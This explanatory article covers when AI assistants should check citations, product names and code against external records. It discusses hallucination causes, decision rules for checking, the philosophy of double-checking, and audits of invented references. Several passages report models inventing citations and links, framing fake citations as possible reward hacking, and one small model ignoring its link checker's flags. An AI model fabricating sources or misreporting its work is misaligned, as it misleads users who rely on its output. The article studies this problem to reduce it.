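# When an AI assistant should check its output against external records before delivering it

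## What it means to check an output against an external record

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned from a very large body of text. Much of what they write is a matter of taste or reasoning, but some of it makes claims that a source outside the model can settle or help settle, such as whether a paper exists, whether a company already owns a name, or whether a piece of code comes from someone else's project. Any such source is an external record. Examples include trademark registers, bibliographic databases, indexes of public code, and package registries, the catalogues from which programmers install ready-made software.

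One ordinary request can call for checks against several kinds of external records. Suppose a small firm that makes bicycle lights asks an assistant for a launch plan. The plan proposes a name for the new light, cites two papers on how well drivers see cyclists at night, and ends with thirty lines of code for a sign-up page, including a line that imports a package for validating email addresses. The owner finds nothing odd in the plan, but reading it can't show whether the name belongs to a competitor, whether both papers and the package exist, or whether the rest of the code closely copies a project whose licence forbids the use.

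### Why a model can write all this with no record behind it

A citation follows a standard form, with surnames, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field and a journal that publishes in it, and a model trained on millions of references can reproduce that form reliably. But no rule determines which surnames belong with which title. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays to explain this difficulty. Nothing about a person implies their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date has 364 wrong answers to choose from and only one right one. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

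Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly teaches models to guess, because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. When they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, each gave a different title, and all three were believable but wrong.

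Names and code go wrong for other reasons. Proposing a name doesn't require the model to recall a fact. The owner wanted a name that suits a bicycle light, and another maker may have picked the same name for the same reason. A model can also reproduce a function from its training data without the licence, which is often in a separate file.

### The check, and the methods that resemble it

A pre-delivery check is a lookup that the assistant makes in an external record after drafting its output and before the user receives it. The assistant does this through a tool call, in which it sends a request to outside software, such as a search engine or a database, and reads the result. Checking the launch plan might take seven tool calls: one to a trademark register for the name, two for each of the two papers (to different databases), one to the package registry and one to a code index.

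*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi et al., 2026) describes a program that checks references against several scholarly databases. The program splits a citation into title, authors, year and identifiers, then searches the databases in turn for the closest real publication. It accepts a candidate only if the titles are similar enough. A language model then compares the citation with the candidate and gives a score from 0 to 10, which two fixed cut-offs turn into a verdict. The design works because the search is separate from the comparison, so the model only has to compare two descriptions in its input and never has to recall whether the paper exists.

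A self-check lacks that second description because the model re-examines its output without consulting anything outside itself. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of check by the source of the feedback, and notes that gains from outside feedback do not show that a model can find its own mistakes. A self-check can catch a contradiction within a draft, such as a paper dated 2019 in a journal that the plan elsewhere describes as founded in 2022. But if the owner asks the same model whether an invented paper is real, the answer comes from the same parameters that produced the invention. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a blind spot that the verification can share with the work it evaluates, though it cautions that internal checks do not fail in every setting.

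Another approach is to ask the question several times and compare the answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the spread is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups. Ten answers with one meaning score 0, while an even split between two meanings scores about 0.69. A high score suggests that the model is making something up. The method works on errors that change from one attempt to the next, but Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not help when the outputs are systematically wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term self-consistent errors for cases where every sample has the same false meaning. If many web pages credit one of the cycling papers to the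 wrong researcher, all ten samples may repeat the mistake, but checking the bibliographic entry would expose it.

An assistant that retrieves before writing searches for outside documents, places them in the model's input and drafts from them. A search done before the draft cannot check what the draft adds. For example, an assistant could read twenty articles about bicycle lights and then coin a name, but the earlier search could not have looked for that name because the assistant had not yet come up with it. Citations can also be wrong despite retrieval. In discussing legal research tools, Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that access to a case-law database does not guarantee that the search returned the right case. An assistant can retrieve first and check afterwards, and it probably should for a document that matters.

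In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish a storage problem from a control problem. Tools solve the storage problem, because a model that can look things up doesn't need to encode every fact. They don't solve the control problem, which is deciding when the model's own knowledge is enough and how much weight to give a retrieved result.

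### Existence claims and absence claims

An existence claim is a claim that something is on record, such as that a paper appeared in 2018 or that a package is available to install. An absence claim is a claim that nothing conflicting is on record, such as that a name is free or that nobody has published an idea. A matching entry supports an existence claim but refutes an absence claim. An empty search only partly supports an absence claim.

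Assistants rarely state absence claims outright. In the launch plan, the assistant proposes a name, and the owner assumes it is free. The code implies claims of both kinds, since the import line implies that a package exists and the other lines imply that no one else's licence restricts them.

An empty search result is weak evidence that something does not exist, because most records are incomplete. The "closed-world assumption" in database theory treats anything missing from a database as false. This is safe for a company's list of its own employees, and nearly safe for a package registry if the install command fetches from that same registry. It fails for the published literature, so Naboulsi calls the existence of a reference an open-world lookup. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, an audit of citations in AI survey papers, concedes that its method cannot distinguish a paper that no database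 has indexed from one that does not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, hold that a reference either exists or does not, but they too attribute some unmatched references to formatting faults and gaps in the databases.

Suppose that one in ten of an assistant's citations is fictitious and that a database holds nine in ten real papers. Out of 100 citations, the 10 fictitious ones and 9 of the 90 real ones will be missing from the database, so a missing citation is about as likely to be real as fictitious. If the assistant also searched a second database of the same quality, with unrelated gaps, only about one real paper would be missing from both, and a citation missing from both would have a 92% chance of being fictitious. In practice the gaps overlap somewhat, since an obscure conference paper or a report in Portuguese is likely to be missing from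 both.

The second database helps only if the assistant combines the results sensibly. In *HALLMARK*, a test set for citation checkers, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) warn against flagging a reference whenever a single source returns nothing. In the example, that policy would wrongly flag about 17 of the 90 real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when none of the sources lists the paper or when a record contradicts the citation, and otherwise marking it uncertain.

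The same reasoning applies to checking whether a name is free. If one proposed name in five conflicts with an existing one, and a search finds 70% of conflicts, an empty search lowers the chance of a conflict from 20% to 7%. The search is well worth doing, but an empty result doesn't establish that the name is free. More searching lowers the chance of a conflict further, but never to zero.

Naboulsi needed questions for which no correct citation exists, so the study's claims of absence had to be reliable. For each candidate, the procedure searched four databases, allowing for some differences in spelling, and rejected the candidate on any partial match. It also rejected candidates too close in meaning to any of the top five search hits. The procedure rejected some candidates that were probably fine, but for an absence claim that is better than accepting a candidate for which a correct citation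 exists.

### What a lookup can return

| Result | Existence claim: "this paper exists" | Absence claim: "this name is free" |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Supported | Refuted |
| Partial match | Something similar exists; the details need comparing | Possible conflict; how close is too close depends on the field |
| No match | In doubt, and more so the more complete the record | Partly supported, and more so the more complete the record |
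| Record unreachable | Nothing learned | Nothing learned |

Whoever designs a check chooses where a partial match begins and ends. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) scores how closely a citation resembles the best candidate, counts 0.85 and above as existing and anything under 0.60 as fabricated, and labels anything in between unresolved. Some partial matches are harmless, because one piece of work may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. Lee's *citecheck* (2026), which is separate from the similarly named tool by Khajavi and colleagues, allows for this. When the evidence does not support a safe replacement, the tool leaves the entry for a person to review.

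An unreachable record is easy to confuse with an empty one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) acknowledges that websites that block automated visitors or limit their requests can cause false alarms about web addresses. Lee's tool therefore reports network faults, failed logins and rate limits separately. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) credits the checking system CiteAudit with another remedy, trying several sources in turn so that one failure does not end the search. The confusion does more harm when the check is meant to confirm that something does not exist. Counting a timeout as "no match" wrongly flags a sound citation, which someone will probably look into, but it wrongly clears a conflicting name, which no one then has a reason to check again.

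### A hard case: the right paper with the wrong authors

A citation contains several existence claims: that a work with this title exists, that these people wrote it, and that it appeared in this journal in this year. The distinction between a match and a mismatch applies to each claim rather than to the citation as a whole. If one of the cycling citations has the correct title, journal and year but the wrong authors, the lookup contradicts the claim about authorship and supports the others.

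Researchers disagree about what to call a citation that gets details of a real paper wrong. Khajavi and colleagues would class it as a minor fault, since the intended paper exists. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, treat a substantial mismatch in the author list as equivalent to citing a non-existent work, but excuse small variations in names and differences in venue or year. Naboulsi calls the same discrepancy an ordinary error if the citation still points to the intended work and a fabrication if it identifies a different real one. Kim and colleagues note that academic venues have not agreed on a definition. Sometimes the record itself is wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes entries in the ACM Digital Library, a major computing archive, where the stored reference data contained an altered version of an author list that was correct in the printed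 paper.

Before accusing an author, a journal needs to decide which of these definitions a faulty citation meets. An assistant that has not yet delivered its draft mostly doesn't, because the citation needs correcting under any of them. The main risk for the assistant is correcting it too quickly. If the draft relied on a different paper with a similar title, copying the author names from the record produces an accurate reference to the wrong paper. A genuine link can also lead to a different paper from the one named in the citation, and a check that tests only whether the link opens will miss the mismatch.

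### Four numbers that describe a check

In this example, an assistant checks 1,000 citations, 20 of which are faulty. Prevalence is the share of items that are faulty before any check, here 2%. The detection rate is the share of faulty items that the check flags. If it flags 18 of the 20, the detection rate is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the check wrongly flags. If it flags 49 of the 980 sound citations, the false-positive rate is 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty. Here, 18 of the 67 flagged citations are faulty, so precision is 27%.

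People often find that last figure surprising in a check that catches nine faults in ten and wrongly flags only one sound item in twenty. The cause is the low prevalence. With *d* for detection rate, *f* for false-positive rate and *p* for prevalence,

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When the same check runs on a batch in which 30% of the citations are faulty, it raises 270 correct flags and 35 false ones, a precision of 89%. Because precision varies with the share of faulty items in the batch, Kim and colleagues compare checkers by detection rate and false-positive rate, which do not.

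Gaps in a record cause false positives in checks on existence claims and missed errors in checks on absence claims. A check on an existence claim raises a flag when it finds nothing, so if a database lacks 10% of real papers, any checker that flags every empty result has a false-positive rate of at least 10%. A check on an absence claim raises a flag when it finds something, so a search that misses 10% of conflicting names has a detection rate of at most 90%, and the missed conflicts reach the user without a flag.

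## When a check is worth making

Whether to make a check depends on how well it works, as measured by its detection rate and false-positive rate, and on how much harm an error would do. Catching nine in ten faulty citations is very valuable in a court filing but matters little in a reading list that one person will skim and throw away.

### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it improves a decision, on average. Information that could not change the decision has no value. If the owner of the bicycle-light firm would keep a name whatever the trademark register contained, searching the register would be a waste of time. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, which it credits to Howard (1966), to AI agents that answer questions about images. An agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain outweighs the resources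 it uses. The paper defines the value of a tool call as the chance of a correct final answer with the call minus the chance without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in a single run, so in practice any estimate has to come from many similar cases.

For a pre-delivery check, the comparison takes a few lines. Let *p* be the chance that a drafted item is wrong, *q* the chance that someone catches the error later, and *L* the loss if nobody does. Delivering the item unchecked then loses *p*(1 − *q*)*L* on average. A check with detection rate *d* leaves only the errors it misses, which lose *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)*L*. But the lookup costs *c*, and if the item is sound, the check wrongly flags it with probability *f*, at a cost of *A* per false alarm. The check is worth making when the loss it prevents exceeds the costs it adds:

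*p* × *d* × (1 − *q*) × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *A*.

This simplified derivation assigns no cost to an error that someone catches later, although fixing it takes work, and it assumes that the assistant replaces every error it flags with something correct. It also assumes that *q* is the same with or without the check, but a reader who believes that software has verified the citations may read them less carefully. The rule adds up dollars regardless of who pays them, though the user usually bears the loss and the assistant's developer may pay for the lookup. Finally, it compares checking now only with never checking, not with checking later.

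The figures in these three cases are invented.

| | Citation in a court brief | One name on a list of fifty | Ten-line sorting function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Detection rate, *d* | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a later catch, *q* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Loss if nobody catches it, *L* | $5,000 | $40 | $500 |
| Cost of the lookup, *c* | $0.05 | $1 | $0.05 |
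| False-positive rate, *f* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Cost of a false alarm, *A* | $5 | $2 | $2 |
| **Expected loss prevented** | **$180** | **$2.80** | **$0.23** |
| **Expected cost of checking** | **$0.29** | **$1.08** | **$0.65** |

Checking the citation is clearly worthwhile because it saves more than 600 times what it costs. It would still be worthwhile if the loss were $10 instead of $5,000.

The sorting function might copy code from a project whose licence forbids the use. There are only a few sensible ways to write a short sorting function, so a search of public code will often find matches even when nothing was copied, which makes the false-positive rate high. The lookup costs five cents and prevents 23 cents of loss, but false alarms add another 60 cents to the cost. The check would be worth making if the false-positive rate fell below about 9%.

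Suppose that launching the bicycle light under a conflicting name would cost the firm $2,000. Each name on a list of fifty has a one-in-fifty chance of being used, so a conflicting name on the list carries an expected loss of $40. With these figures, each lookup passes the test, and checking the whole list would prevent $140 of expected loss for $54.

But the owner could first cut the list to three. Each finalist has a one-in-three chance of adoption, so each lookup prevents about $47 of loss, and three lookups prevent the same $140 for $3.24. Even if a false alarm costs ten times as much once the owner has grown fond of a name, the three checks cost only $5.40. However, waiting means the search will rule out at least one finalist about 45% of the time, and all three roughly once in 170 times, which would send the owner back to the list. The assistant may also never learn which names made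 the shortlist. It could offer to check the finalists when it delivers the list, or check the two or three names that it recommends itself.

### Two simple policies

An assistant rarely has good figures for all seven quantities, which makes a simpler policy attractive. One such policy is to check everything. The argument for it goes like this:

1. A model cannot reliably tell which parts of its own draft are wrong.
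2. A lookup costs a few cents, while an error that reaches the user can cost thousands of dollars.
3. Checking everything therefore costs less than the errors it prevents.
4. So the assistant should check everything that an external record could settle.

A theorem by Blackwell and Good supports checking. As Woodard (2022) notes in *Why Double-Check?*, they showed that gathering more information always maximises expected utility when the information is free. But lookups are not free, and the theorem assumes that whoever gathers the evidence weighs it properly, which models often don't do. Liu and colleagues found that when a tool returned a wrong result to an agent whose answer had been right, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases, a figure they regard as a rough estimate.

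One objection to step 2 is that it understates the effort of checking, because it compares the easiest lookup with the most serious error. Most items in most drafts look more like the sorting function than the court citation, and a long answer can contain hundreds of them. Constant checking also doesn't reliably give the best answers. In an experiment reported in *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time, but it would have scored 0.94 by searching only where it helped.

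The best argument for always checking is that deciding whether to check also takes effort and can go wrong. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, gives the example of always checking that a door is locked after closing it. Someone with this habit will often check a door they know is locked, but the rule may still work better than any other they could realistically follow. This seems right for court citations, where the benefit of checking exceeds the effort by so much that no plausible correction to the figures would matter. The argument doesn't justify looking up every ten-line function, so "always check" is a good rule only for particular kinds of output.

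The other simple policy is to check only when unsure:

1. A check can improve an item only if something is wrong with it.
2. The model's uncertainty shows which items are likely to be wrong.
3. Checks on confident items will therefore mostly confirm what was already right.
4. So the assistant should check an item only when its confidence falls below a fixed threshold.

Step 1 is sound. Wu and colleagues likewise point out that the worse a model does alone, the more any tool can help, and that no tool can improve its performance on a task it already does perfectly.

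Step 2 is weaker because a model may show no doubt about errors it repeats in every answer, in which case this policy would never check them against a database. The signal can still be useful without being perfect. If an assistant can make only twenty lookups, checking the twenty least certain items should beat choosing at random, provided that uncertainty tracks error at all. The signal also doesn't have to be the model's own statement of confidence. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the model's internal activity, and these generally predicted when a lookup was needed better than the model's own reports did. But neither approach helps with an error that doesn't affect the signal.

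Using confidence alone to decide when to check also ignores the stakes. Confidence is at best an estimate of *p*, which is only one of the rule's seven terms. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about choosing which tools to give an agent. Suppose one tool would add 0.6 units of value at a cost of 6, a second would add 0.3 at a cost of 1, and a tool must add at least 0.2 per unit of cost to be worth having. Only the second tool qualifies, but a threshold on value alone cannot accept it and reject the first, because the first has the higher value. A threshold on confidence alone has the same defect when the stakes differ from one item to the next.

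The natural repair is to let the threshold move. Rearranging the rule gives the chance of error above which a check pays:

*p* > (*c* + *fA*) / (*d*(1 − *q*)*L* + *fA*).

With the invented figures, a check is worth making when the chance of error is above about 1 in 12,000 for the court citation and 1 in 350 for the sorting function. An assistant that is 99.9% sure of both should therefore check only the citation. Once the threshold depends on the stakes, "check only when unsure" becomes the original rule, and the assistant has to estimate the stakes as well as its own reliability.

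### Checking what one already knows

Looking something up despite being 99.9% sure of it can seem confused. Several philosophers hold that a person who knows the answer to a question should not inquire into it. On that view, a check is appropriate only for someone who doesn't know the answer or no longer knows it.

A person who looks at the dial on a stove may be checking whether the stove is off, or only whether the dial is dirty. In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) says that they are checking the stove if they have an attitude such as wondering or curiosity about whether it is off, and argues that these attitudes involve suspending judgment. It would be hard to make sense of someone who said they knew who had won the 2016 presidential election but were curious who had won it. So a person who double-checks the stove goes from believing that it is off to suspending judgment, and then back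 to believing it.

Friedman accepts that double-checking can be rational. The same evidence can sometimes justify either believing or suspending judgment, though not both at once, so a person who knows an address may reasonably look it up again. But evidence can also become too good to justify suspending judgment. Someone having lunch with their mother, for example, can't reasonably suspend judgment about where she is. Similarly, a person checking a stove might look at the dial, feel the burner, phone a neighbour and then phone a friend. Their evidence improves each time, and eventually another check would require suspending judgment when the evidence no longer justifies it. Friedman doesn't say exactly where that point is, but suggests that it is close to the point at which people are fully aware that they know.

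Woodard goes further and argues that a person can know something and rationally double-check it at the same time. The opposing argument, as Woodard sets it out, is that double-checking is inquiry, inquiry requires suspending judgment, a person who suspends judgment ought not to believe, and knowledge requires belief. Woodard rejects the premise that inquiry requires suspending judgment. Inquiry requires being open to correction, and people can be open to correction about things they still believe. If checking suspended knowledge, a well-prepared student who finished a mathematics exam early and checked her answers would stop knowing them for those few minutes, while a classmate who ran out of time would go on knowing his, which seems backwards.

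People who already know something can still gain from checking it. Woodard lists these possible gains: certainty, knowing that they know, more confidence, stronger justification, a belief less likely to be shaken by new evidence, and sensitivity to other sources of error. Biologists who had already found dense bodies in blood platelets with a light microscope could still learn something by using an electron microscope, because the two instruments rely on different physical processes.

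Opponents point out that "I know it, but I'd better check" sounds odd. Woodard answers that it stops sounding odd once the speaker adds a reason, such as wanting to be certain. The opponents reply that the speaker must then be of two minds. But Woodard argues that "although I know the boat is seaworthy, I'd better check, to be certain" also sounds fine, and that its speaker can't be changing their mind halfway through. The oddness may have a psychological source. *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* discusses the philosopher Guido Melchior's book *Knowing and Checking*, in which he holds that people tend to think they don't know something while they are checking it, even though knowing does not require checking.

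One could also deny that anyone needs to check what they know by arguing that high stakes take the knowledge away. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, describes a host who has made two similar-looking sandwiches, one with peanut butter and one without nuts, and remembers which is on the right. Then a guest turns out to have a severe peanut allergy. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes affect what a person knows, can say that the host no longer knows which sandwich is safe. Fantl and McGrath (2007), in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, support the view with the principle that if a person knows something, it is rational for them to act as if it is true. Handing over the sandwich from memory alone would not be rational, so by this principle the host doesn't know that it is safe.

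Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence bears on what a person should believe, reply that the host has the same evidence as before and still knows, but should now act differently. Woodard adds that knowing something may permit a person to act on it without requiring them to, so a host who knows can still check first. Both sides think the host shouldn't serve the sandwich without checking. The decision rule works on either view because it includes a chance of error and a loss but no term for knowledge.

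Weatherson thinks that interests affect what people know, but that people lose knowledge because of long odds rather than high stakes as such. He still accepts that people can have reason to check what they know. In his main example, which comes from the philosopher Jessica Brown, a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning knows which kidney is diseased but reads the notes again before operating. If the surgeon had misremembered the examination, the belief would have felt exactly the same, but reading the notes would expose the mistake. Weatherson takes from Melchior the idea that a check should be sensitive to error, meaning that its result would be different if the belief were false. So a cook who doubts a good kitchen scale can test it against a worse one, but not against itself.

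The best reason to look up a citation that a model probably has right is that the model might have written a false one with the same confidence, whereas a database would probably have returned no match for it. The database can be useful even if it has gaps. Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that people ought to double-check when they get evidence that their reasoning may be faulty. A developer's finding that 5% of a model's citations are wrong seems to be evidence of this kind, and it applies even to citations that look sound.

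Weatherson also argues that the surgeon shouldn't read the notes a seventeenth time, because guarding against having misread them sixteen times in a row isn't worth the trouble. The decision rule supports a similar limit on checking the court citation. If the citation passes its first check, a second check with the same error rates but unrelated blind spots prevents about $20 of expected loss. A third prevents about $2. A fourth prevents 22 cents but costs 30 cents, so the assistant should stop at three. Sending the same query to the same database again is worth almost nothing, because it would miss whatever it missed the first time.

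### What raises or lowers the case for checking

When everything else is equal, how easily the user can undo a mistake matters most, because it largely determines *L*. Replacing a name in a slide deck takes a minute, while replacing it on five thousand printed boxes could cost more than the launch earns. The name therefore deserves more checking before it is printed on the boxes than when it is only in the deck, and the best time to check is usually just before the step that is hard to reverse. Later review makes a check less necessary, but only if the reviewer looks for that kind of error. A senior lawyer who reads a brief for its argument, for example, may not look up any of the citations.

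Whether a check is worth making also depends on what the user asks for. Someone who wants fifty rough ideas in the next minute loses little from a bad one and will resent the wait, but someone who wants a name to register next week has in effect asked for the search. A user may also have reasons to avoid outside lookups. Feng and colleagues list privacy exposure among the drawbacks of giving an agent more tools, and a search for an unannounced product name could reveal it to whoever runs the search service.

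Records also change at different speeds. The author list of a 2018 paper will probably be the same next year, but a trademark register keeps receiving new applications, so a model's memory of it goes out of date, and so does last month's search. Friedman notes that a person who asks again whether the stove is off is, strictly speaking, asking a slightly different question, because the time has changed. The difference hardly matters if nobody has touched the stove, but it is a good reason to search the register again if the firm chose a name in March and plans to launch it in September.

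Sometimes the record does not contain the answer. A bibliographic entry with only a title, authors and a year can confirm that a paper on cyclists at night exists, but not that the paper found what the launch plan claims. For a check of the paper's findings, *d* is zero, so the lookup is worth nothing however much depends on the answer, and the assistant would have to open the paper.

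## Citations: whether the source exists and supports the claim

Checking a citation properly means confirming that the source exists, that its details are right, and that it says what the draft claims. Each check is harder than the one before. A database lookup can usually settle the first two, but not the third. Tests from 2026 suggest that, for assistants that can search, unsupported claims are now far more common than invented sources.

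### Checking one reference step by step

Suppose the launch plan says that drivers notice a flashing rear light from twice as far away as a steady one, and cites a 2018 paper by Marsh and Okafor (an invented example). If the citation includes a DOI, the permanent code that publishers register for an article, the assistant can start by looking it up to find the title, author list, journal and year. A matching title is strong evidence that the paper exists. If the code leads nowhere or to a different paper, something is wrong, but the paper may still be real because a model can attach the wrong code to it.

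The assistant then searches for the title. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) explains that titles work better than other details because references often shorten authors' names to initials or replace them with "et al.", journal names are abbreviated, and many references have no DOI. The tool scores how similar two titles are by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer title, and subtracting the result from 1. It accepts a score of 0.9 or more, so a 60-character title can differ by up to six characters.

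One database isn't enough to check whether a source exists. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a tool that first searches Crossref, a large DOI registry that can lack preprints, regional journals and older work. If the match is poor, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which cover more but have entries of varying quality.

The next details to check are the authors, journal and year. When the title matches but some authors don't, Abbonato's tool subtracts half a point from its confidence score for each percentage point of authors that fail to match. A reference with a perfect title and half its authors wrong scores 75 out of 100, before further deductions. Small citation errors were common long before AI. Abbonato cites studies in which 25% to 54% of references contained at least one inaccuracy, so a wrong year alone is weak evidence that a model invented the reference.

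Finally, a person or program has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. If Marsh and Okafor tested only steady lights, the citation would pass every earlier step but still not support the claim.

Software reliably fetches records and compares titles, but it makes more errors in the earlier step of splitting a printed reference into its parts. In the first pass by Zhao and colleagues, 4.9% of references had no match. After a language model removed entries that weren't academic works and extracted the titles again, the figure fell to 1.54%, so about two thirds of the apparent gaps weren't due to missing papers. An assistant checking its own draft can avoid most of these errors by writing out the title and authors as separate fields. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools that start from finished documents, using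 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The tools caught between 18 and 32 of the problem references, but all five also flagged many sound ones.

### Dead links and invented links

Assistants often cite web pages. When a link doesn't open, the page may have disappeared, or the model may have made up the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch distinguish the two cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages. Their program requests each page and, if the request fails, checks whether the archive holds a copy from any date. A link with an archived copy is stale, and they count a link without one as invented. To avoid false alarms from sites that block automated visitors, they leave out pages that return an "access forbidden" code.

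It seems safer to treat the rates Rao and colleagues report as estimates that could be off in either direction than as lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so this test counts a real page as invented if the archive never copied it and it has since gone offline. Rao and colleagues call the rates lower bounds partly because they exclude links they couldn't classify. But when they opened a sample of those links in a real browser, most led to working sites, so excluding them can't have hidden many invented links.

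Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. DRBench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and they took existing answers to these from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from 32 fields, which they put to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. These three models produced 168,021 links. All the systems in the study could search the web. They date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

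On DRBench, 5% to 18% of links failed to open, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% were invented. On ExpertQA, 8.2% of links failed to open. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and was 17.4% for Claude's answers about healthcare.

Two of the ten DRBench systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models, which search and answer in a single step. But Google's agent supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 agent links and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models. The gap is therefore better evidence about Google's agent than about deep research agents in general.

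### Why access to search did not prevent invention

Search seems to help. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for computer science citations and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of them, though these were references to papers, not links. But a model that can search still writes each link as text, and nothing forces it to copy the address from its search results. Some systems are designed to prevent this. Rao and colleagues give the example of WebGPT, an early research system that collected references only from pages it had visited. Commercial assistants may instead write addresses from memory.

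A system that copies links from a search index will sometimes copy a stale one, whose page has since disappeared, so stale links offer a clue about which systems do this. About 65% of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, compared with none of the roughly 110 failed links from four of OpenAI's search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the four models weren't drawing their links from search results, although they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it. They also suggest that agents may combine parts of several pages' addresses into one that looks plausible.

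GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per ExpertQA question, over four times as many as Gemini, but its links were twice as likely to fail.

One remedy, which Rao and colleagues recommend exploring, is to let an assistant output only links it has opened. Another is to check the links afterwards.

### Giving models a link checker

Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line tool that labels a link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They gave it to three models along with 435 questions from ExpertQA. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. Claude and GPT-5.1 could do this while writing. Gemini's interface didn't allow search and the tool in the same turn, so Gemini drafted its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn.

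| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool | Links the tool could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

These are large improvements. However, the paper's detailed breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 0.6%. The two figures are compatible only if the breakdown also counts links that the model proposed and later dropped.

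A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse in a preliminary run. It called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work. Ordinary software could have deleted the flagged links without relying on the model to remove them.

The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these links from their main study in a real browser. They found that 11% were dead, 32% showed the page, and 57% showed a paywall or similar barrier on a working site. So an unclassified link usually leads to a working site, but the assistant often can't read the page.

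The experiment measured only whether links opened. If a model replaced an invented link with a working page unrelated to the claim, this counted as an improvement, even though readers would find the new error harder to spot.

### How often invented references reach print

Audits of published papers measure how many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. The AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyses the 100 invented references that GPTZero reported. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audits the computational linguistics conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The most recent audit, *Testing Our Foundations*, covers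 computing education. Zhao and colleagues examined PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, as did Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) in *Fabricated citations*. Badalova and Mayr summarise the methods and results of *Fabricated citations*.

| Audit | What counted as invented | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari: NeurIPS 2025 | Non-existent works, and real works with altered details | Company scan, then classification by hand | 100 references in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted |
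| Sakai and colleagues: ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | No such work found, or at least two key details wrong | Title matching, then a manual check of 2,950 papers | 20 papers (0.3%) in 2024, 275 (2.6%) in 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations*: computing education, 2021–2026 | Demonstrably false details and no valid matching record | Title and author matching, then a manual check of 464 references | 30 references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026 |
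| Topaz and colleagues: PubMed Central, 2023 to early 2026 | Identifier doesn't fit the reference, and no major database lists the title | Identifier lookup, title search, then AI and human review | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
| Zhao and colleagues: PubMed Central, 2020–2025 | Rise in untraceable titles above the rate before language models | Title matching, with no verdict on individual references | 0.27% of references by August 2025 |

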